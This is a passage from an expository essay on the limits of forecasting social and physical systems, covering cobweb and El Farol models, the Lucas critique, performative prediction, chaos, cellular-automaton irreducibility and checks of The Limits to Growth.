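| 0.5 | 11 | 9.5 | 10.25 | 9.88 | 10.06 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 8.5 | 12.25 | 6.63 | 15.06 |

The forecasts settle only if each change in the forecast moves the price by a smaller amount. Economists have called this pattern the cobweb since the 1930s because its path between the supply and demand curves looks like one. If the rule is nonlinear, the path can also become chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially.

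A more flexible forecaster could still succeed in the third row by moving only halfway towards the last outcome each time. Starting from 11, the forecaster sees a price of 8.5 and publishes 9.75, then sees 10.375 and publishes 10.06, which is nearly correct. The forecaster could also work out the rule, because two forecasts and their outcomes determine a straight line, and then solve for the forecast that matches its own outcome, which is 10. Both methods depend on farmers' reactions staying the same, and random changes in the weather would make the rule slower to learn.

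### When no point forecast is correct

Arthur's El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, shows what happens if the reaction is not continuous. In a simple version, 100 people each want to go to the bar only if no more than 60 people are there. If everyone believes the published forecast, all 100 go when it is 60 or lower, and nobody goes when it is higher, so every point forecast is wrong by at least 40 people.

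A probabilistic forecast can still be right. Suppose that when people hear there is a 46% chance of overcrowding, each of the 100 people independently has a 60% chance of going. On average 60 people turn up, and more than 60 turn up on about 46% of nights, as forecast. This works because each person's chance of going changes gradually with the announced risk, whereas everyone switched together when the forecast was a single number.

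Differences between people can also make a correct point forecast possible. If the 100 customers each have a different limit, from 1 to 100, and go only if the forecast is below their limit, a forecast of 50 is correct because the 50 people with limits of 51 or more will go. The original problem is hard to forecast because everyone has the same limit and believes the same announcement.

Arthur's own version had no public forecaster. Each simulated customer had several rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and used whichever had worked best recently. Attendance varied from week to week but averaged about 60, so a pattern prediction succeeded even though a point forecast would have been difficult. The simulation added to the fixed-point argument by showing that customers with poor and conflicting predictions could still fill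 the bar to about the right level.

Probabilities do not solve every problem, though. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the 1954 question to an economy in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. This makes the 1954 theorem less reassuring for forecasters, who usually want to use as much data as they can get. However, Jordan's result does not show how often real economies have this problem. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that in most cases of self-defeating public forecasts, at least one correct forecast exists.

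### Followers and avoiders

Whether people follow the crowd or avoid it affects what a forecaster needs to know. In Palacio-Vera's model, people choose between two actions. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who take the road they expect to be emptier. After each round, people revise their expectations by a fraction of their last error.

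Suppose everyone is a hermit and the balanced outcome is that 60% take the first road. If they expect 50%, then 70% take it. If they correct their whole error, they next expect 70%, only 50% take it, and the cycle repeats forever. But if they correct 80% of each error, their expectations go from 50% to 66% to 56.4%, and keep getting closer to 60%. A forecast of 60% then eventually comes true even if few people believed it at first. The forecaster has to work out where the system will settle, but does not need to know how credible the forecast is.

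If everyone is a tracker, the model has no single outcome, because whatever share people expect becomes the actual share. Any forecast that everyone believes will therefore come true, so the main obstacle is getting people to believe it. Palacio-Vera gives the example of a forecaster who knows that the outcome will be half of whatever he announces. If he publicly predicts 7/8, he can privately and correctly predict 7/16.

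Mixed groups also settle, and they do so fastest when the two types are equally common, because their reactions cancel out. Palacio-Vera therefore thinks correct public forecasts are mainly possible where a significant share of people avoid the crowd. The result is plausible for roads, but it concerns the eventual outcome rather than traffic on a particular day. It also holds only if people adjust before something else changes the balance, and the model leaves out sudden thresholds like the one at El Farol.

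### When a new policy breaks an old pattern

A forecast can also change behaviour through the policies that governments base on it. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that, over nearly a century, British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Others found similar patterns for prices, and the relationship became known as the Phillips curve. Many economists in the 1960s took it to mean that a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation.

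A simple version shows what could go wrong. Suppose that

inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5),

with all figures in per cent. For many years people have expected 2% inflation. An economist who looks at the data from those years finds that 5% unemployment goes with 2% inflation, and 3% unemployment goes with 3% inflation. The government decides that this is a good bargain and holds unemployment at 3%.

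In the first year inflation is 3%, as the economist forecast. But workers and firms notice, and now expect 3% when they negotiate wages and set prices. Inflation rises to 4%, then 5%, and keeps rising by one point a year for as long as the government keeps unemployment at 3%. The economist's curve matched past data perfectly, but only because people had expected 2% inflation throughout, and the policy changed that expectation.

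The United States broadly followed this pattern in the 1970s, although jumps in the price of oil also raised inflation. Unemployment averaged 4.5% and inflation 1.6% in 1965. By 1975 they were 8.5% and about 9%. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned in the late 1960s that the supposed trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last once people came to expect higher inflation.

In 1976 Robert Lucas turned this point into a general criticism of economic models, now called the Lucas critique. The numbers in an economist's equations partly reflect how people responded to past policies, so those numbers may change if the policy changes. This weakens forecasts of what will happen under a new policy the most. If policy stays much the same, an equation fitted to past data can still forecast well, even if nobody understands why it works.

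Lucas and his followers wanted models built on things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and technology, so that the modeller could calculate how people would respond to each policy. Central banks' DSGE models come from this programme. They usually assume "rational expectations", an idea from a 1961 paper by John Muth. Under this assumption, people's expectations match the model's own forecasts on average, so in effect everyone in the model has already found the fixed point.

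In *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, Beinhocker (2013) objects that this assumes away the limits of what people can know about a complicated economy. The objection is fair, but simulation doesn't avoid the Lucas critique either. Farmer's simulated house sellers follow a fixed schedule of price cuts. If a government taxed empty houses heavily, real sellers might cut their prices faster, and a simulation with the old rule would give the wrong answer. An agent-based modeller needs to know how the agents' rules will change, just as Lucas needed to know how people's expectations would change.

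### Why rules for beating the market stop working

Financial markets react to forecasts especially quickly, because traders who believe a forecast can make money from it. Suppose a reliable published method predicts that a share now priced at 100 dollars will be worth 110 next week. Traders immediately buy the share until its price is close to 110. It may well cost 110 next week, but the predicted rise has already happened, and readers who act late earn nothing.

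If traders use all public information in this way, only new information will move the price, apart from the ordinary return that investors require for waiting and taking risks. New information is by definition hard to predict. This is the core of the efficient-market hypothesis. The forecast that no public rule will earn extra profit is a fixed point for the market, because it can remain correct after everyone has read it.

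Real markets only partly meet this standard. In 2016 the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 characteristics that academic papers had used to predict which shares would do better than others. Between the end of each study's data and its publication, the average profit from trading on these characteristics was 26% lower than in the study. After publication it was 58% lower than in the study. The first fall suggests that some of the original profits were luck, since the papers had not yet been published. The larger fall after publication fits the idea that investors then began to trade on the findings. But part of the profit survived, perhaps because such trading is costly or risky.

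The size of price movements is easier to predict than their direction. Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, so a trader can sometimes expect a rough week without knowing whether to buy or sell. Large daily movements are also far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Beinhocker reports that price changes follow a power law, a distribution that allows for these large movements. If the exponent is 3, a common estimate for shares, changes at least twice as large are about one-eighth as frequent. He goes too far when he claims this refutes the efficient-market hypothesis, since prices can make large jumps and still be unpredictable. But the power law is a good example of a numerical regularity in a market whose next move nobody can forecast.

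### Reflexivity

The investor George Soros has argued since 1987 that markets are reflexive, meaning that investors try to understand a market and act on what they believe, which changes the market and forces them to revise their beliefs. Because these beliefs are always partly wrong, he concludes that social science cannot find timeless laws or make definite predictions.

Beinhocker tries to define reflexivity more exactly. A reflexive system needs feedback, agents whose internal picture of the world can change, and an environment complicated enough that they have trouble learning the right picture. By this definition, a room thermostat or an autopilot is not reflexive, because it has feedback but never changes its own rule. Computer programs that trade shares and learn from the results, however, can form a reflexive market with no people in it.

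A forecaster must then predict both what the agents will do under their present rules and how those rules will change. Beinhocker agrees with Soros that this often makes accurate forecasts very difficult or impossible. But he distinguishes a forecast of a future state from a testable prediction, which can be about the past. For example, Darwin's theory implied that rocks older than the Cambrian period should contain fossils, and researchers later found them.

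In an investment bubble, belief in high returns can fulfil itself for a while. Biggs describes the scheme that Charles Ponzi ran in Boston after the First World War, which promised investors a 50% return in 45 days. Ponzi paid early investors their profits with later investors' money, which made the scheme look genuine and attracted more people. But if every investor withdrew their money with the promised profit, new investment would have to grow by half every 45 days, or about 27-fold a year. Arithmetic therefore shows that the scheme must fail, but the date depends on when investors lose confidence. A widely believed forecast of that date would probably bring the collapse forward.

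### Retraining on a forecast's own effects

Machine-learning researchers have recently returned to the questions of 1954, because banks, schools and websites now use automatic predictions on a large scale. A bank's credit model, for example, affects what applicants report about themselves, and the bank then retrains the model on the new applications. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced a general theory of this process in 2020 and named it performative prediction.

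A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that it helped to produce gives the same model back. This is another fixed point. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate the 2020 condition under which repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle on a single stable model:

*εβ*/*γ* < 1.

Here *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the model's numbers change by one unit. *β* limits how quickly the slope of the error score that training minimises can change, and *γ* is the least amount by which that score must curve upwards around its minimum. Loosely, people's reactions to the model must be weak compared with how clearly one model fits the data better than another.

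For a forecast of a single number, scored by its squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal and the condition becomes *ε* < 1. In the election example *ε* is 0.2, so republishing the last result works. In the unstable farm example it is 1.5, so republishing is not guaranteed to work, and here the errors grow. The modern condition generalises the cobweb rule to models with many adjustable numbers.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that retraining slows as the strength of the feedback approaches 1. If each round leaves 20% of the error, two rounds remove 96% of it. If each round leaves 95%, removing 90% takes about 45 rounds. That may be acceptable for a website that retrains every hour, but an economist who publishes once a year would need about 45 years, during which people's reactions would surely change. A 2026 paper on language models, *Retraining Seeks Stable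 Signals*, relates the same kind of stability to models that repeatedly learn from text produced by earlier models.

Many real decisions involve a threshold, which makes reactions to forecasts discontinuous. Public schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin that pupils' actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. They also give an example from the 2020 paper, similar to the El Farol problem but with only two outcomes, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no single forecast is stable.

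Farina and Perdomo solve this by choosing at random among several models. They use learning methods whose average error over many rounds comes close to that of the best fixed model for the data that appeared. Picking at random from all the models such a method has produced gives a stable mixture, however people react. In the example with outcomes of 0 and 1, a method that publishes the average of past outcomes soon stays close to one half. The outcomes are then 0 and 1 about equally often, so no fixed forecast would have done better on those data. Stability prevents endless retraining, but it does not make the next outcome easier to predict, and every forecast is still wrong by about one half.

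Perdomo (2025) proves a similar result about probabilities, showing that a forecaster can always learn randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, even if people react discontinuously, provided that the outcomes stay within known limits. The forecaster doesn't need to know the reaction rule beforehand, which removes one of the main obstacles in the 1954 argument. But the method requires repeated forecasts and their results, so it suits loans and exam results better than a one-off revolution. It also assumes that the reaction rule stays the same while the forecaster learns. Farina and Perdomo extend their own guarantee to reactions that depend on all previously used models.

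A forecast can meet Perdomo's standard and still be useless. In a hypothetical group of many similar banks, depositors believe whatever a regulator announces, so the chance of a run equals the announced chance. If the regulator always announces 50%, half of the banks suffer runs. The forecast is right on average, but it doesn't identify which banks will fail. If the regulator announces 0%, no bank has a run, and every forecast is exactly right. Announcing 100% would be just as accurate but would ruin every bank. When forecasts have this much influence, the regulator cannot use accuracy to choose which one to publish.

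## Chaos and computational irreducibility

Some systems are hard to forecast even when they follow a fixed, exactly known rule and nobody reacts to the forecast. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is worthless. In a computationally irreducible system, there is no faster way to find the outcome than to run the process step by step. A system can have either property without the other, though people often treat them as the same problem.

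### How fast an error grows

A standard example of chaos is the rule that replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Here *x* can represent the size of an animal population. A very small population grows almost fourfold in a year, while a very crowded one eats all its food and nearly dies out. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, and so on.

The table follows the rule from two starting values that differ by one millionth.

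| Step | Starting from 0.300000 | Starting from 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

A small gap doubles at each step on average, but it almost quadruples when *x* is close to 0 or 1 and shrinks when *x* is close to one half. Growing from one millionth to one tenth is a 100,000-fold increase, which takes about 17 doublings, or about 17 steps. In this example it took 18. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only about 10 steps, because ten doublings multiply a gap by 1,024.

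Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give the general formula for how far ahead one can forecast a chaotic system:

*T* ≈ (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*₀).

Here *T* is the forecast horizon, *δ*₀ is the error in the starting data, and Δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept. The Lyapunov exponent *λ* is the average rate at which small errors grow, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. For the population rule, *λ* is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. The horizon depends only weakly on *δ*₀, which appears inside a logarithm. It depends much more on *λ*, since halving *λ* doubles the horizon.

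Knowing that a system is chaotic therefore isn't enough to work out how far ahead you can forecast it. Suppose errors in a forecast of national output doubled every two years, and statisticians knew today's output to within 0.5%. The error would take six years to reach 4%. Chaos that slow would hardly affect a forecast for next year.

### Predictable averages

Although nobody can forecast the population rule's path for long, mathematicians know exactly how often *x* falls in any given range. In the long run, the share of steps at which *x* is below a value *a* is

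(2/π) arcsin √*a*.

So *x* is below 0.1 about 20% of the time and above 0.9 another 20%, but between 0.45 and 0.55 only about 6% of the time. Almost every starting value gives these same percentages. A number chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception, such as 0.75, which the rule maps to itself.

A forecaster can therefore say that *x* has a 20% chance of being below 0.1 a thousand steps from now, without knowing its present value. This is like Hayek's pattern predictions, but with exact numbers. The forecast would no longer hold if the rule changed, which is a much bigger worry in an economy than in a mathematical example.

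The population rule is also McCauley's doubling rule in different units, because if *x* = sin²(π*y*/2), then *y* follows his rule. The unusual histograms he warned about come only from specially chosen starting numbers, so a histogram can still be a reliable forecast.

The change of units also gives a closed-form solution:

*x*ₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √*x*₀).

One can use this formula to calculate the millionth value without calculating the 999,999 before it. But the formula multiplies arcsin √*x*₀ by 2ⁿ, and any error in that value grows by the same factor, so a system can have a formula and still be chaotic.

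### Systems without a shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, studied what happens when there seems to be no formula. His best-known example, rule 30, is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all change according to the same rule. A new cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. The new cell is black if exactly one of these statements is true:

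- the cell above and to the left is black
- at least one of the other two cells is black

Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are:

```
row 0            1
row 1          1 1 1
row 2        1 1 0 0 1
row 3      1 1 0 1 1 1 1
row 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
row 5  1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

The middle cell of row 2 is white because all three cells above it are black, which makes both statements true. The middle cell of row 3 is black because only the first statement is true.

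The middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and seems random from then on. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) reported that its first billion cells never settle into a repeating pattern and that 500,025,038 of them are black. He offered prizes for answers to three questions about the column, including whether anybody can compute its *n*th cell in less than about *n* steps. Running the rule row by row takes about *n*² cell updates.

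Wolfram contrasts this with rule 150, a similar automaton that does have a shortcut. In the column next to the middle one, the *n*th cell is black if *n*, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. One million has 20 binary digits and ends in six zeros, so the millionth cell is white. Finding its color this way requires checking at most 20 digits instead of computing a million rows.

Nobody has found such a shortcut for rule 30. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very simple ones. A machine that computes the middle column by reading the binary digits of *n* from last to first would need at least 8,191 internal states, whereas a handful are enough for rule 150. Other kinds of shortcut could still exist. All three prize questions were open in October 2026, according to the *Rule 30* page of Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, an amateur research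 project. Wolfram strongly suspects that rule 30 is irreducible, but nobody has proved it.

Here we know the first row exactly, so the starting data contains no errors. The population rule, by contrast, has a shortcut but is chaotic.

Wolfram thinks irreducible systems are common in nature. He argues in *Computation All the Way Down* that even if we know a system's rules, we may have no better method than "basically just running the system and seeing what happens". In a passage that Fourmilab (2021) quotes, he expects a detailed model of every transaction in an economy to contain a great deal of irreducibility, but he also thinks the transactions produce a robust overall equilibrium, much as molecules do in a gas. So he does not conclude that every feature of an economy is unpredictable.

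### Predicting the large scale

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld test whether an irreducible system can be predictable on a large scale. They point out that forecasters rarely need every detail. The two physicists therefore tried to coarse-grain Wolfram's automata, replacing each block of cells with one cell that keeps only part of the information.

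A coarse-graining is valid if a second automaton can correctly update the merged cells without the details lost in merging. For every possible starting row, running the original automaton and then merging its cells must give the same result as merging the cells first and then running the second automaton.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld merged its cells in threes and coloured a merged cell black only if all three were black. The merged cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. A row of black merged cells therefore loses one cell from each end at every step. A row of ten with white merged cells on either side vanishes after five steps of rule 128, or 15 steps of rule 146. The forecast is exact but leaves out all the smaller details.

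Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 256 of the simplest automata, in which each cell has two colours and depends on three cells in the row above. They found a valid coarse-graining for 240. The other 16 were rule 30, which is the most famous candidate for irreducibility, rules 45, 106 and 154, and the mirror images and colour-reversed versions of these four. They did not know whether they had failed on these 16 only because they lacked the computing power to try larger blocks.

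The 240 successes are also less impressive than they sound, because a valid coarse-graining can be trivial. Rule 110 can be set up to carry out any calculation that a computer can. Along with its mirrored and colour-reversed forms, it is the only one of the 256 rules that researchers had proved irreducible in the sense used by Israeli and Goldenfeld. Israeli and Goldenfeld noticed that Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If a merged cell is black for that block and white for every other block, all merged cells are white from the next step onwards. This coarse-graining gives a correct forecast, but only of the fact that 01010 will not return.

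*Prediction* (2010) reports that rule 110 "becomes relatively simple and predictable" when coarse-grained, which makes the result sound more useful than it is. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this forecast trivial in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, and offer a better example, a 14-colour automaton invented by Albert and Culik that can simulate any other cellular automaton. A four-colour coarse-grained version correctly reproduces three types of lasting structure and leaves out everything else. But this result depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in a part of the rule that Albert and Culik had left unspecified.

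Their traffic example is closer to social forecasting. In rule 184, each black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits. Merging the cells in pairs and recording only how many cars each pair contains (zero, one or two) gives a three-colour automaton that predicts where the jams will be. This loses track of which cell in a pair a car occupied, but a traffic planner doesn't need to know that.

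Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that nearly all cellular automata have a valid coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. An automaton's large-scale behaviour comes from applying one short rule repeatedly, so it cannot be as varied as the behaviour of a system with an arbitrary rule. Their experiments with thousands of randomly chosen automata support this, although some of the coarse-grainings they counted were trivial.

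*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) takes these results to mean that a predictive theory may only require finding the right level of description. That is a reasonable hope for economics, but the right level may not include the quantity a forecaster wants to predict. Rule 110 can be coarse-grained only in certain ways, and the same may be true of an economy.

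For example, suppose two countries have the same output today, but banks in the first have borrowed ten times as much as banks in the second. A fall in share prices could cause a slump in the first country and do little harm in the second. Today's output therefore does not determine next year's, so output alone is not a valid coarse description. Adding bank debt might be enough, or the forecaster might also need to know which banks owe money to which. Forecasters can learn only from data how many such quantities a useful forecast requires.

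### Looking for chaos in economic data

In the 1980s economists began to test whether the ups and downs of real economies were chaotic. If they were, a simple rule might explain booms and slumps without outside shocks. It might also make short-term forecasts possible, since errors take time to grow.

The population rule shows the kind of pattern they were looking for. If you plot each value of *x* against the next one, all the points lie on a single curve, even though the list of values looks random. Random numbers would fill the whole square. In mathematical terms, the curve has one dimension and the filled square has two. More generally, a chaotic system with a few variables leaves a low-dimensional pattern, while random numbers fill whatever space you plot them in.

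Brock (1985), in *Distinguishing Random and Deterministic Systems*, set two requirements for identifying low-dimensional chaos in a data series. The series must have a low dimension compared with random numbers that resemble it in other ways, and stretches of it that start out similar must later diverge. Brock found only weak evidence of such chaos in America's postwar output. But only about 150 quarterly figures were available at the time, very few for detecting a complicated pattern that measurement errors partly hide.

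Brock then worked with W. Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman on the BDS test, which checks whether similar stretches of data occur more often than they would if every value were an independent random draw. Economists have often found this pattern in share returns, but the clustering of turbulent days can produce a positive result without chaos.

A later paper, *Is There Chaos in the World Economy?*, estimated the Lyapunov exponent directly and allowed for random noise. It tested output series from several countries and in many cases rejected the hypothesis that the exponent was positive. This may mean that outside shocks explain business cycles better than chaos does.

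Economies would still be hard to predict if the exponent is negative. An error in today's data would fade away, but an oil crisis next year could spoil the forecast. Better statistics about the present would help even less than in a chaotic system, because most of the error would come from events that have not happened yet.

The tests also cannot rule out chaos with many variables. A forecaster without a theory could look for a past moment that resembled the present and see what happened next. If two independent quantities matter and each must match to within a tenth of its range, it takes roughly 100 observations to find a match. With 20 quantities it takes about 10²⁰. No economy has a history that long, so a chaotic economy with that many variables would in practice look like pure noise.

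### Players who never settle

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, looked for this kind of chaos in simulated players instead of economic data. In their games, two players, Alice and Bob, each have 50 possible moves. Galla and Farmer drew both players' payoffs for every pair of moves at random, then kept them fixed while the players learned.

Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it after each round:

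new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current habits.

The players then choose moves with high scores more often. The number *α* controls how quickly they forget. If *α* is 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as a new one, and if *α* is 0, the players never forget. Experimental economists use this type of learning rule because it describes people's behaviour in simple games fairly well.

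Alice and Bob tended to settle into fixed habits if they had short memories and one player's gain was roughly the other's loss. If they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, their habits usually kept changing, either in a repeating cycle or chaotically. The most complicated behaviour appeared when the players had long memories and their interests partly conflicted, and Galla and Farmer say they do not know why.

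In the most complicated cases, so many quantities varied independently that neither player could have predicted the other from past behaviour. Galla and Farmer conjecture that in some of these games, no other way of learning from experience would do better. Large changes in payoffs also came in bursts between quiet periods, as in financial markets.

Later papers help explain when this happens. Suppose Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Alice wins if the sides match while Bob wins if they differ. If each always makes the best reply to the other's last move, they cycle forever. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) measured how large such cycles are relative to the combinations of moves that neither player wants to change. This relative size explained more than three quarters of the variation in how often several more realistic learning methods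 failed to settle. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) studied larger groups and found that players settle under narrower conditions as their number grows.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that every complicated market reaches an equilibrium. They are weaker evidence that real markets are chaotic, because real payoffs are not random, and people may design markets and other institutions so that participants can learn what to do. Galla and Farmer report that learning speeds measured in experiments fall near or inside their chaotic region, but most of those experiments used games with few moves. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos is possible even when each player has only two moves, but leaves open whether real players behave this way. The bursts of volatility don't show that markets are chaotic either,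 since several other kinds of model produce them.

### The same limits apply to simulation

People often cite chaos and irreducibility as reasons to replace equations with simulation. They are good reasons to use simulation to study how a system behaves, but they also limit how well a simulation can forecast.

A simulation of a chaotic system needs accurate starting data just as a formula does. Computers usually round numbers to about 16 significant digits, so a simulation of the population rule stops following the true path after about 50 steps, even if the modeller enters the exact starting value.

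The simulation also needs the correct rule. If a modeller uses 3.999999 instead of 4 in the population rule, the forecast fails after about 20 steps, even with a perfect starting value and no rounding. Boffetta and colleagues describe imperfect knowledge of a system's laws as an unavoidable source of unpredictability, separate from errors in the data. Economists know the rules of an economy far less accurately than this modeller knows the population rule. They also cannot assume, as Boffetta and colleagues deliberately do, that the forecaster observes the system from outside.

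Irreducibility seems to favour simulation, because it means that no formula can replace running the steps. It need not prevent forecasts, since a computer may run the steps faster than they happen in the world, but the simulation must reproduce every step that matters. If an economy had no valid coarse description, a modeller would have to simulate every person and whatever influences each person's decisions.

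No agent-based model comes close to that. Jaraiz's simulation, for example, is a coarse description of an economy, and it can forecast well only if most of what it leaves out does not matter. An economist who writes three equations for the same country makes a similar but usually stronger assumption. We therefore cannot tell from irreducibility which of the two will forecast better.

Simulation offers a practical way to estimate the forecast horizon. Meteorologists run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and see how long the results stay close together. If you did this with a thousand starting values within one millionth of 0.3, the population rule would give nearly the same answers for about 10 steps. The answers would then spread out until they matched the long-run percentages, and after that only those percentages would be useful as a forecast. An economic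 modeller can do the same with uncertain data about banks or households. But this measures only the effect of errors in the starting data. If the model's rules are wrong, all thousand runs can agree on a wrong forecast.

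## The Limits to Growth and its later checks

The main worry about the most famous simulation of the world economy was that its rules might be wrong. The simulation grew out of a model that the engineer Jay Forrester built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1970. Forrester thought people need simulation because they are bad at working out what their own beliefs imply. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) traces this to the way people learn. Someone who touches a hot stove is burnt at once and learns to look for causes close to their effects. But in a society with many feedback loops, the cause of a problem may lie decades back or in a different part of the system.

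His main example is a city with too few jobs that builds cheap housing. The housing attracts poor people from elsewhere and takes up land that employers could have used. Unemployment rises, and the city responds by building more cheap housing. Everyone involved may understand their own part of the process and still be surprised by the result.

Hayek thought that nobody could gather the facts, though computers could do the rest. Forrester thought almost the reverse, that people usually know enough about the parts of a social system but cannot see how those parts will interact. A computer can calculate the interactions reliably, but it will calculate the consequences of false assumptions just as reliably. In the housing example, the result depends on how many people move to a city because of cheap homes, and somebody has to measure that.

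Forrester's method, system dynamics, describes a system by its stocks, such as people or factories, and the flows that change them, such as births or investment. It does not model individual agents. He built his world model for the Club of Rome, a private group concerned with long-term global problems. A team at the same university then developed it into a larger model called World3 and published the results in *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972).

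### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Population and capital each grow through a reinforcing loop. More people have more children, who later have children of their own. More factories and machines produce more output, and part of that output becomes new factories and machines.

Balancing loops work against this growth. If food per person falls, more people die. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. As the best ores and oil fields run out, industry needs more capital to extract the same amount from poorer ones.

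The last of these loops causes the collapse in the book's main run. Suppose 7% of the world's capital wears out each year, and investment adds 10% when mining uses no capital. Capital then grows by 3% a year. If mining ties up 30% of capital, investment falls to 7% and only replaces what wears out. If mining ties up 50%, investment falls to 5% and capital shrinks by 2% a year. Farms and hospitals then suffer too, because they depend on industry for fertiliser, fuel and equipment.

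Delays turn this decline into an overshoot, in which the population grows beyond what the world can support. A population with many young people keeps growing for decades even if each couple has fewer children, and families take time to adjust to new conditions. In the simulation, the population therefore keeps rising after industry begins to shrink, until hunger and poor health care raise the death rate.

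The book's main run, called the standard run, assumes no great change in human values or in how the world economy works. It begins in 1900, and by 1970 the population has grown from 1.6 to 3.5 billion and about 95% of the resources are still in the ground. Growth nevertheless ends well before 2100.

That is less surprising than it sounds, because the amount used each year keeps growing. Meadows and colleagues assumed that resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grew by 4% a year, they would last *n* years, where

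(1.04ⁿ − 1)/0.04 = 250.

This gives about 61 years. A supply twice as large would last about 78 years, so doubling it adds only 17.

Meadows and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the collapse. With twice the resources, pollution ends growth instead. If industry also recycles most materials and cuts pollution per unit of output to a quarter, food runs short. If farm yields then double and parents have only the children they want, soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together still cause a collapse before 2100. Only runs in which people also choose to limit industrial output and family size avoid a collapse.

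But most of these technical improvements happen only once. At 4% growth, output quadruples in about 35 years, which cancels a fourfold cut in pollution per unit. If pollution per unit fell by about 4% every year, total pollution would not grow. Much of the dispute about World3 is over whether to expect one-time or continuing improvements.

### Scenarios and predictions

*The Limits to Growth* describes its runs as predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". Meadows and colleagues compared them to predicting the motion of a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can predict that the ball will slow down, stop and fall, but predicting how high it will go requires precise measurements. In Hayek's terms, the runs were pattern predictions. Meadows and colleagues deliberately left the vertical scales off their graphs and made the time axis vague.

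The comparison with a ball assumes that we can predict the general shape of the curve without knowing the dates, which critics dispute. We can predict a ball's general path because people have watched many balls fall, but nobody has watched a world economy reach its limits, so the shape of the curve is as uncertain as the dates.

The book also makes the much stronger claim that, without a major change in the present system, growth of population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This forecast will be hard to score because it is conditional. If output is still growing in 2072, a defender could say that solar power or smaller families were the major change. The warning might also have defeated itself by persuading people to change course.

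Readers disagree about when industrial decline begins in the standard run. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026) puts the peak in industrial production at 2010. *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (Bardi, 2025) places the start of the industrial collapse between 2010 and 2020, and an article on the website Resilience places it in the mid-2020s.

Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* can fairly tell some critics that it presented a scenario, not a prediction. Branderhorst (2020), in the master's thesis *Update to Limits to Growth*, notes that people have repeatedly and wrongly accused the book of predicting that resources would run out by 1990. Energy modellers similarly defend their long-range runs as tools for diagnosis. But anyone who excuses a missed date this way cannot count a good match as evidence for the model. Bardi, a chemist and member of the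 Club of Rome, tries to keep this defence and still claim predictive value when he writes that models "can start being seen as predictive tools" as the future gets closer.

### Which scenario fits best

The first systematic check came from the Australian researcher Graham Turner. In 2008 he compared about 30 years of new data with three of the twelve scenarios from 1972:

- the standard run, now usually called "business as usual"
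- "comprehensive technology", in which technical solutions are applied everywhere but people's priorities stay the same
- "stabilized world", in which people also limit births and industrial output

The standard run fitted best, and Turner reached the same conclusion in 2012 and 2014. The 1972 model could not have used these data, so this was an out-of-sample test. But it compared the three scenarios only with one another, so one would have come out closest even if all three had fitted poorly.

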